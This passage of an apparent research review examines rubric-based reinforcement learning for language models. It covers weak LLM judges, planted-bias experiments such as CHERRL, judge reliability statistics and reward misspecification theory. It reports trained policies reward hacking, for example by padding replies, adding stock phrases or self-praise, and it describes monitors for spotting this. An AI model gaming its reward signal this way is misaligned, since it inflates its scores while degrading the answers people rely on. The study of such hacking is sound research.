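| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trend is more informative than the starting level. Criteria whose verdicts changed in the last 25 steps are presumably often borderline cases, where judges make the most mistakes. A rate of 63 per cent at the first check therefore doesn't mean that 63 per cent of all credited points were wrong.

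Training with the weak judge improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The results were similar on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 conversations using the physicians' criteria. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277. (The paper puts this loss at 25 per cent of the gain, but its table gives 19.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but with the weak judge their exploitation rate also started near 39 per cent and climbed by about 25 points.

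To find out what the training judges were getting wrong, the researchers collected 53,447 criteria that a judge had credited and the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and described each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences. Three mistakes account for nearly all of them, in roughly equal shares:

- *Partial credit* (36.0 per cent). A criterion asks how to take the baby's temperature and what reading counts as a fever. The reply covers only one of these, and the judge credits the whole criterion.
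- *Reading in what isn't there* (34.6 per cent). The reply warns that babies dehydrate quickly, and the judge infers advice on fluids that the reply never gives.
- *Matching the topic instead of the claim* (29.4 per cent). The reply mentions that hospitals treat fevers, and the judge accepts this as advice on when to go to one.

The instructions told the judge to withhold credit if any part of a criterion was missing, except in lists of examples, so giving partial credit violated them. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect general limits of model judges. That is plausible, but the same two models described and sorted every case, which could make the mix look uniform.

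### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. Their *self-internalisation gap* compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view. A program puts the rubric into the policy's instructions and samples ten responses to each prompt. It then computes how probable the same policy finds those responses when it sees the rubric and when it sees only the prompt:

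gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy's output without the list in its prompt becomes more like its output with it. The calculation doesn't use a judge.

In each of the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then stalled or reversed, while with the strong judge it kept closing until the end. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so a developer watching it would have had no reason to stop early. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap would have lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent when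 choosing by the training judge's score. Training too long therefore lowered the panel's reward only slightly in these runs.

The gap is a useful measure because responses written with the rubric in view make a good target. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could read the criteria, about twice the best score it reached without them after training with the weak judge. These informed responses stayed good throughout training, so the gap closed because the policy's ordinary responses improved. But the informed responses are a good target only by the rubric's standard, so if the rubric omits something important, a closing gap does not reveal the omission.

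### Planting a known error

The judges in these runs had many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to trace how a policy discovers any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant an error themselves. In their training environment, CHERRL, the policy earns

training score = rubric score + 0.5 × b

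where b is 1 if the response contains a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. Because the program records the two parts separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus. They tried four features: particular words, good wishes, praise of the response itself and a fixed layout. Each had its own run on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and a larger Qwen model both scored the rubric and detected the feature.

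The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues count exploitation as starting when the bonus has noticeably inflated the average score and the feature has become common among top-scoring responses. On HealthBench, it started at step 68 for good wishes, step 91 for a stock closing phrase ("feel free") and step 460 for self-praise. On VerInstruct, it started at step 116 for a family of words around "empower", step 301 for a three-part layout and step 478 for self-praise. The policy did not exploit good wishes on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in time. A rare judge error therefore doesn't always spread within a training run, even when exploiting it would raise the score substantially.

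How early the policy exploited a feature depended on how often the feature already appeared in good responses. Over the first 60 steps, the researchers measured the ratio of the odds of finding the feature in responses that scored well on the rubric to the odds in those that scored badly. The ratio was just over one half for self-praise, which the policy exploited last, and close to 1 for the three features it exploited earliest. This is probably because training makes good responses more common, along with whatever habits they contain. The finding rests on only six runs, but the order was the same in the runs the researchers repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

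After a policy had found a feature, use of that feature usually rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part layout. Qwen3-4B produced this layout only 66 per cent of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features, so the policy had to learn how to produce the layout before it could benefit from using it.

The policy scored lower on HealthBench when it learned to exploit a planted bonus than when it trained on the plain rubric score. Plain training raised its result from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus, it ended at 44.4 for the stock phrase, 43.2 for good wishes and 36.1 for self-praise. The first two bonuses therefore erased most of the gain from training, and the third left the policy below its starting point. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the policy fell from 31.7 to between 23.7 and 27.3 with the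 three bonuses.

The damage was much smaller on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares pairs of answers. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the planted biases. If so, a held-out test doesn't protect a developer when the test's judge has the same weaknesses as the training judge.

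CHERRL simplifies the problem in several ways. Its supposedly clean rubric score also comes from a model judge with its own biases, and nearly all the results concern one small policy. The bonus is also large, given that any rubric score above 0.5 counts as success.

Knowing when the exploitation began also lets researchers test methods for detecting it. An agent that compared early and late responses in the training logs, without seeing the two parts of the score, estimated all six starting points with a combined error of 120 steps. The three-part layout, which spread so gradually that its start is hard to date, accounted for 82 of those steps. Simpler monitors that examined sixteen fixed checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison can't measure the false-alarm rate.

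### Testing a judge before training

Measuring a judge's agreement with experts before training gives developers little warning that the judge is too weak. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, a gap of only four points, yet the exploitation rates in their runs differed threefold by the end of medical training. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in that judge's runs may have been correct.

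Two judges with the same agreement rate can differ greatly in how easily an optimiser exploits them, because the rate counts wrongful credit and wrongful refusal alike. A policy can learn to produce more of whatever earns undeserved credit, but it gains nothing from a wrongful refusal. In science, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 24.2 per cent of criteria, wrongly giving credit on 19.8 per cent and wrongly refusing it on 4.4 per cent.

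*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge notices small differences that matter. It measures *invariance*, the probability that a verdict stays the same after a harmless edit, such as a change of format or word order, and *sensitivity*, the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it. A judge could get perfect invariance by passing every answer, or perfect sensitivity by reversing its verdict after any edit, so neither figure means much without the other. Most earlier tests of judges measured only invariance.

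In their test, model judges assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widen the claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others raise its strength, for instance by deleting "may". A model wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 meaningful edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones, and only these entered the test. Seven model judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90 per cent of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits.

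On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to meaningful edits, at 56.1 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 9.3 per cent. All seven judges changed their verdict more often when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim stronger, with averages of 38.3 and 26.2 per cent. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21 per cent of the time. If a judge gives the same verdict to "this usually helps" and "this always helps", the score does not reward a policy for writing the accurate one.

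The test covers one kind of judgement, and most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, so the figures may not carry over to medical criteria or to a judge like GPT-5.4. A coarse scale can also hide a difference that the judge did notice. (The abstract adds that scope and strength respond in opposite directions when a model is told to be accurate, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet run.)

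Chen and colleagues also show that high agreement with a public benchmark can be misleading, because a judge can reach part of it without assessing quality. They built predictors that use only surface features, such as length and punctuation, to guess the preferred answer in four public collections of paired answers. The predictors were right for 55 to 67 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is correct 59.7 per cent of the time.

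### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

Expert verdicts are expensive, and some developers turn instead to statistics that need none. These come from classical test theory, the branch of psychometrics that treats a test score as a true score plus error. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines what they reveal about a model judge. The best known is KR-20, which measures how consistently yes-or-no items rank the people taking a test. With a rubric, the responses take the place of the people and the criteria take the place of the items. A standardised version of the formula is

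reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of criteria and r is the average correlation between them. The formula has no term for the judge. If responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the result is high. If the criteria cover unrelated matters, as a good rubric's criteria may well do, it is low even when the judge makes no mistakes.

Zhu demonstrates this with constructed answers to science questions, for which the correct verdict on each of ten criteria is known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 of these answers and made errors on 4.72 per cent of criteria. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so anyone using KR-20 to measure the judge's reliability would have rated a flawless judge almost the same. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72 per cent and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20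 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

A judge's mistakes can raise KR-20. If a fluent answer leads the judge to credit several missing points, the criteria appear consistent with each other. In Zhu's data, independent errors at the same rate would have given a KR-20 of about 0.47, but the real judge's errors clustered and brought it back up to 0.52. During training, KR-20 should fall as a policy's responses become more alike, even if the judge hasn't changed.

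Two other statistics, the dependability index and the Livingston–Lewis estimate, can be mistaken for the accuracy of a judge's pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of six criteria out of ten, Zhu's judge made the right decision for 90.0 per cent of answers. Its dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.516, and a flawless judge would have scored 0.541. The Livingston–Lewis estimate was 0.759, against 0.750 for a flawless judge. This method treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how well a pass or fail on the ten reflects the answer's standing on the whole pool. An exam board may need that estimate, but a developer who trains on a fixed rubric needs to know whether the judge applies its criteria correctly.

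Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each criterion, which requires correct verdicts for at least some answers. Here Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 per cent of missing points and rejected 0.1 per cent of those present, so nearly all its errors were the kind a policy can exploit. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the developer can see which criteria to rewrite. These rates come from one judge and artificial answers. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on them, because it follows from how the statistic divides the variation in scores.

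### When the criteria are met and the response is worse

Even a perfect judge reproduces the rubric's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such errors in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel compared this policy's responses to 500 prompts with the original model's, then the same judges compared the same responses without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when using the rubric, but the original model on 78.4 per cent without it.

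The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this pattern to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way in which it could be wrong, bloated or beside the point. Every criterion in the fever rubric before the penalty F also rewards the reply for containing something.

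The policy improved on these presence criteria, which carried most of the points. The weighted share it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for criteria about avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can satisfy. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The self-internalisation gap kept closing throughout this run, so it gave no sign of a problem.

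However, the judges without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions were to rate five qualities, including conciseness, before the overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions tend to favour the original model's shorter responses, so the 78.4 per cent partly reflects how the judges were instructed.

The fall in factual correctness needs similar care, because the scale counts false claims. A response with one or two minor errors gets a 5 and one with three or four gets a 3, whatever its length. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same prompt, responses that met more presence criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. Counting errors is still reasonable, because a parent who acts on one false claim may be worse off with the longer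 response, but it penalizes longer responses more than an error rate would.

A better judge also reduced this problem. In medicine, the overall rating, given by GPT-5.4 alone, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The weak judge therefore caused some of the damage in its runs. But even with the strong judge, the policy trained in science won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without a rubric.

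The effect was much smaller on HealthBench prompts. The overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, and the panel without a rubric preferred the original model on 57 per cent of the prompts where both methods of judging produced a majority winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics, in which physicians put 22.5 per cent of the weight on avoiding faults. But that balance can't explain why the panel without a rubric preferred the original model less often, because the policy had trained on the RubricHub criteria in both cases. A simpler reason may be that the policy's responses to these prompts grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

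No physician compared the two sets of responses. The check against experts covered only verdicts on single criteria, not overall preferences, so the claim that the trained policy got worse rests on three models that may all favor shorter responses. Each configuration also ran only once, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The evidence for the presence-criteria explanation is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Another possible explanation is that a weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others. Mahmoud and colleagues say their account could be tested by changing the weights or adding criteria against specific faults and then training again, but they leave this to future work.

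## Criteria and the judgements they carry

About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rewarded replies for containing something. Most of that share came from the choice of criteria, which a designer makes before setting any weights. To choose criteria, a designer has to settle several questions on which reasonable people differ: what counts as quality, whose view to ask, which parts of quality a judge can check, how finely to divide it, and what each point on a scale means.

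### Two lists for the same parent

Suppose a developer asks an emergency doctor and an adviser on a parents' helpline for five criteria each for the fever reply.

| Doctor: the reply… | Helpline adviser: the reply… |
|---|---|
| says that a baby under three months with a fever needs to see a doctor the same day | says what to do first in its opening sentence |
| names at least four warning signs | names no more than two warning signs |
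| explains how to take the temperature | avoids medical terms |
| warns against giving medicine without checking the dose for the baby's weight | says when to check the baby again |
| explains how to spot dehydration | stays under 120 words |

A doctor and an adviser might each write five criteria for scoring replies to a parent with a sick baby. A 400-word reply that meets all five of the doctor's criteria, opens with the first step and says when to check again meets only two of the adviser's. A short reply can meet all five of the adviser's criteria and only the first of the doctor's. Neither designer has made a mistake, because the doctor is worried that the baby will get worse overnight and the adviser is worried that the parent will stop reading after three lines.

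Other people have a stake in the reply too. A hospital might want a criterion that penalises sending healthy babies to its emergency department, and the chatbot company's lawyers might want a disclaimer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for self-driving cars. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators all have interests in how a car drives, and the right balance between those interests may depend on the region or the vehicle.

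The choice of criteria also depends on what a judge can check. The adviser wants a reply that a tired parent can follow, but two judges could easily disagree about that, so she writes "under 120 words" and "avoids medical terms" instead. Each criterion is a proxy for ease of reading, within a rubric that is itself a proxy for the quality of the reply. A reply can meet the word limit and still be hard to follow, for example if it leaves out verbs to save space.

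### Dividing quality into criteria and levels

Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) wanted each criterion in *DOGBENCH*, a benchmark in which AI agents update the user documentation of open-source software, to test a single observable decision. For example, when a change lets a settings file contain several documents, they consider "Explains multi-document values well" too broad and suggest separate criteria for three facts the reader needs, such as that later values override earlier ones.

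Finer criteria are easier to judge, but they also change what the total measures. If every criterion carries one point, splitting "explains how to take the temperature" into where to put the thermometer, how long to leave it and what reading counts as a fever triples that topic's weight. Liu and colleagues tried to merge overlapping criteria in their own rubrics, but kept the overlap because merging sometimes lost important distinctions.

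Language models wrote those rubrics. One agent researched each software change, another step turned the findings into criteria, and a model from a different family challenged the criteria. To check the rubrics, Liu and colleagues asked project maintainers to comment on candidate updates without being told which agent had written each one. A model drafted criteria from the comments, and the maintainers corrected and approved them. This produced 242 criteria for 23 documentation changes, compared with 361 in the generated rubrics.

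The generated rubrics covered 91 per cent of the maintainers' criteria, but the maintainers' rubrics covered only 60 per cent of the generated criteria. Of the 137 generated criteria without a match, 76 were routine or defensive checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as a ban on invented commands. Maintainers who later saw the generated lists often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of, so the extra criteria were often valid, though maintainers may have considered many of them less important.

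Reviewers also ranked the less critical criteria differently. Some cared much more about style than others, and some wanted comprehensive documentation while others preferred a simple path a reader could follow. Liu and colleagues concluded that no single set of weights would fit these preferences, so they gave every criterion one point and dealt with critical failures separately.

For grading, the differences between the two kinds of list mattered fairly little. When Liu and colleagues scored the same updates with both, the two scores put pairs of updates in the same order 85 per cent of the time. Nobody trained an agent on either kind. If someone did train on the generated rubrics, about two in five criteria would be ones that the maintainers hadn't asked for, at least not in the same form. (Two of the authors are affiliated with a company that builds documentation agents.)

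A scale adds another decision. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, a tool that helps people write rubrics and revise texts with them, give each criterion between three and six levels and compute

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) ÷ L

where the weights w add up to 100, each s is the level that the judge chose, and L is the number of levels. Since the lowest level is 1, a text at the bottom on every criterion scores 33 with three levels and 20 with five. That offset is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but the equal steps between levels are not. Raising a reply from dangerous to merely poor earns as many points as raising it from good to excellent, unless the designer has written the levels so that those steps really are worth the same. Bai and colleagues argue that calibrating levels takes expertise that many people who write rubrics lack. Their tool therefore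 grades the rubric itself against a second rubric.

### What a Korean writing rubric rewarded

A study of school essays shows how much these decisions can contribute to a total score. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays. Students wrote six of them, and four language models told to write like pupils at a given school level wrote the other 24. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points.

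The three readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. They started from an official framework that gives 10 of its 45 points to expression. Their version gives 50 of its 100 points to expression and adds two criteria for creativity, worth 20 points in total.

The models averaged 71.79 points and the students 53.44, a gap of 18.35. These rows show where the gap came from and where the students did better:

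| Criterion (maximum) | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 |
| Register suited to the genre (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 |
| Creative wording or style (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 |

Spelling and register accounted for 44.7 per cent of the net gap. At every school level, an essay earned all 10 spelling points if fewer than 1 per cent of its words were misspelled, and all 72 ratings of model essays reached that maximum. Flawless spelling might be a fault in an essay meant to read like a young child's, but the rubric could not record it as one.

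The readers agreed well on the total, with an agreement coefficient of 0.82 for the average of three readers, where 1 would mean identical scores. The coefficient was only 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural phrasing. On phrasing, one reader rated all four models above the students, another rated the students above all four, and the third rated the students equal to GPT-4o and above the other three. It is not clear that a simpler scale would have helped, because register and phrasing both used the same choice between 0 and 5 points.

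Park and Han checked whether the gap depended on their scoring choices. They gave all 16 criteria equal weight, then gave the three main parts of the rubric equal weight. They rounded down the 47 scores that fell between the printed scale points, then rounded them up instead. They also removed one student essay and one model essay in every possible combination. The students scored below all four models every time, and the smallest gap was 10 points. Equal weights for the criteria widened the average gap to about 21 points, partly because they reduced creativity's share from 20 points to 12.5.

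None of these checks changed the list of criteria. Without spelling and register, the models would still lead by about 10 points out of a possible 85, so their lead doesn't depend on those two criteria. It could still depend on what the 16 criteria leave out. The sample also has only two student essays for each school level, and the readers guessed the source of each essay while scoring it, which may have influenced their scores.

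If the same rubric were used as a target, an optimiser that started from the model essays would find most of the remaining points in criteria that depend on judgements three readers with the same training did not share. The total score does not show this. The essays fell short of full marks by about 28 points on average, none of them for spelling, and about 20 of those points belong to the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing, on which the readers agreed least.

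### When the list leaves something out

A designer can leave a quality off the rubric because it is hard to check, nobody thought of it, or the experts disagreed about it. The omission may do little harm when the rubric is used only for grading, but it can do a lot when a system is optimised against it. Economists explained why this happens with human workers long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric.

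Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. Teachers are one of their examples, because tests measure basic skills but not curiosity. The worker does some of both tasks on a flat salary, but extra effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. If the employer adds a bonus for each unit of measured output, the best size for that bonus is

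bonus = (B₁ − s × B₂) ÷ (1 + risk term)

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the first and second tasks, and s is the effort on the second task that the worker gives up for each extra unit on the first. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay.

Suppose B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and the risk term is zero. If the tasks don't compete, s is 0 and the best bonus is 3. If each extra unit of test preparation takes half a unit of effort away from curiosity, the best bonus falls to 1. At three quarters of a unit it is zero, and the employer does best to pay a flat salary. A more accurate test shrinks the risk term but doesn't change the numerator. By analogy, a better judge makes it safer to optimise the listed criteria hard only when doing so doesn't take too much effort away from the unlisted ones.

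A language model has no salary and doesn't tire, so the analogy needs some other resource for the criteria to compete over. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a model that doesn't depend on a worker's motives. In this model, the world has L qualities that a person cares about, and more of any of them is always better, but limited resources prevent them from all rising forever. The optimiser receives a fixed objective that covers fewer than L of these qualities and keeps raising the objective's value until no further gain is possible.

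The first theorem is that if this process converges, every unlisted quality ends at its minimum. The proof is that as long as an unlisted quality is above its minimum, the optimiser can raise the objective by reducing that quality slightly and spending the freed resources on a listed one.

To see what happens along the way, take four qualities of a fever reply: coverage of warning signs, practical detail, accuracy and brevity. Quality is their sum, none can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100, the same formula that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use for a content-recommendation system. The rubric lists only the first two. The reply starts out accurate and brief but thin:

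| Each listed quality | Each unlisted quality | Rubric score | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rubric score rises throughout. Quality also rises at first, but it peaks when all four are equal and ends below where it began. No judge made an error, and both criteria measure something the parent needs.

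The minimum of 0 limits the loss here to about two points. The second theorem covers cases without such a limit. In those cases, optimisation eventually pushes the result below any given level of overall quality if two conditions hold. First, some unlisted quality must be able to fall far enough. Second, a large enough change in any direction must be impossible or leave the result below the given level. The second condition typically holds when each further gain in a quality is worth less or takes more to achieve than the last.

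How far this applies to rubric training depends on whether the qualities conflict. Brevity conflicts directly with every criterion that rewards more content. Accuracy also conflicts with those criteria to some extent, because each added claim can be false. A kind tone adds only a few words. In Mahmoud and colleagues' table of ratings made without the rubric, conciseness fell by half while safety hardly changed, roughly as this reasoning would predict.

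Two other assumptions are less realistic. The model's resource limit is fixed, but training can also make a policy more capable, for instance by teaching it to read the parent's message more carefully. This could improve listed and unlisted qualities together. The theorems also describe where optimisation ends, and real training runs stop much earlier, so the theorems don't predict that a given run will do harm.

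Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser hold every unlisted quality constant. Gains in a suitable objective are then real gains, but someone would have to know what the unlisted qualities are. The second is for a person to keep changing the list. They define the *sensitivity* of a quality as the value of a small increase divided by the resources it uses, and prove that listing the most sensitive qualities guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the optimiser wastes nothing. In the table, the listed qualities start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the unlisted ones with 0.07, so the rubric begins with the right two criteria. When all four qualities reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee ends, which is also the point where quality peaks. The right list at the start of training can therefore become wrong later, even if nobody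 misjudged the baby's needs.

### Reward functions written by hand

Engineers have written objectives like this for decades in reinforcement learning, where a reward function adds up points for what a robot or game player does. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained self-driving cars this way and examined ten of them closely. They developed eight simple checks, including whether the reward leaves out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort, or counts one twice, such as by penalizing both a collision and the cost of repairing the damage.

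At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of the outcome itself. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Many rubric criteria also reward what usually accompanies a good outcome, including the one that gives points for a line about urgent care.

Another check is to take two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way and see whether the objective ranks them that way too. Knox and colleagues calculated the reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. The crash earned more in seven of the nine papers that gave enough detail for the calculation. Comparing the two replies in the fever example, one with only the urgent-care advice and one with everything else, is the same kind of check and takes a minute.

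Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before the reward function favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 for a collision. Staying parked earns 0, a completed trip earns 10, and a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15. The average reward is zero when 60 per cent of trips succeed, so the designer has in effect accepted crashes on up to four trips in ten. Under all nine published reward functions, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score better than a parked car, although one function was for a racing game, where that comparison is unfair. A large collision penalty can teach a car that is still learning never to move, so they suggest raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

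All eight papers that explained their design process had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of this process on a simple task, set in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can't eat while thirsty. The designer sets only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

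Booth and colleagues first compared 5,196 reward functions across different learning algorithms and settings. A function that worked well in one setup often worked badly in another, and the functions' rankings were largely uncorrelated between setups. They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings to train the best agent they could. Sixty-eight per cent wrote a reward function that was overfitted to their own setup, and 53 per cent wrote one whose best possible policy was not the intended behaviour.

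The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose someone gives 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 otherwise. Each number seems reasonable, but the agent earns most by standing next to the water and drinking, and never eating. A rubric usually scores a whole reply once, which avoids this exact mistake, but people still tend to judge each criterion by itself, and a list of individually sensible criteria can favour a reply that nobody would want. Developers who edit a rubric until one trained model looks good may also end up with one that suits that model, its judge and the length of that run.

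The checks also require judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward, and called it impractical to verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

### Whether it helps to write the judgement down

Defenders of rubrics can answer that holistic grading involves the same decisions but hides them. Park and Han make this point in favour of transparent rubrics, and their analysis supports it. They could trace nearly half of the gap to spelling and register only because the readers had scored those separately. Explicit numbers in a reward function likewise allowed Knox and colleagues to show that it favoured a crash.

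Explicit criteria help only if someone publishes and examines them. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function and the related settings, so they had to write to the other papers' authors. Averaging scores can also hide disagreement about what a criterion means. The rubric lists "natural Korean phrasing" as a single standard, but the three readers' separate scores show that they applied it differently.

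The defence is weakest when the rubric omits a criterion. A holistic grader can mark down a reply for being three pages long even if no one told her to consider length, but a judge who follows the doctor's list can't, and nothing in the list shows that length is missing. For grading, this may be an acceptable drawback, since other people can check the scores. In training, the policy can get worse on the missing criterion without losing points, so developers also need people or models to judge replies without the rubric and object to problems nobody listed.

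## What the weights mean and how much they matter

After choosing the criteria, a designer assigns each one a weight. In the fever rubric, A (urgent care) carries 4 points, B (temperature) and C (fluids) carry 2 each, and D (likely causes) and E (friendly close) carry 1 each. A doctor would probably read the 4 as a claim that A is twice as important as B. In the formula, it means that a reply that misses A can make up the points by meeting B and C. In a batch of scored replies, A might have little effect on which ones rank highest. These are different properties of a weight, called *stated importance*, *exchange rate* and *influence* here, and a number that is right for one can be wrong for the others.

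### Four points against six

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric's weights as claims about importance that a panel of experts can test. The experts say which criteria are essential, and the designer computes the rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between the weights and the experts' judgments. A negative correlation means that the rubric tends to give more weight to less essential criteria.

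The sizes of the weights matter as well as their order. If the panel ranks the five fever criteria in the same order as their weights, the rank correlation is 1, whether A carries 3 points or 300. But in a weighted sum, the exchange rate between two criteria is the ratio of their weights, so A would be worth 100 times as many Bs at 300 points as at 3. At its current weight, A is worth two Bs or four Es. B to E carry 6 points together, so A must carry more than 6 for a reply with only A, the urgent-care advice, to outscore a reply with the other four. At 7 points, the first reply scores 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54, and the second 0.46.

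A doctor who gave A a weight of 4 was probably comparing it with one other criterion at a time, and may never have considered it against the other four together. The threshold for A to outweigh the others combined also rises as criteria are added. Two more criteria at 1 point each raise it from 6 to 8, although nothing about urgent care has changed.

The same paper proposes a measure that would expose this, called *failure score retention*. It is the largest share of the full score that a reply can keep if it misses one criterion the panel considers core and meets all the others. If A is the only core criterion, the fever rubric's retention is 0.6, and A would need more than 6 points, with the other weights unchanged, to bring it below one half. If the panel counts B as core too, retention is 0.8, because a reply that misses only B loses 2 points out of 10.

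### When the heaviest criterion has no influence

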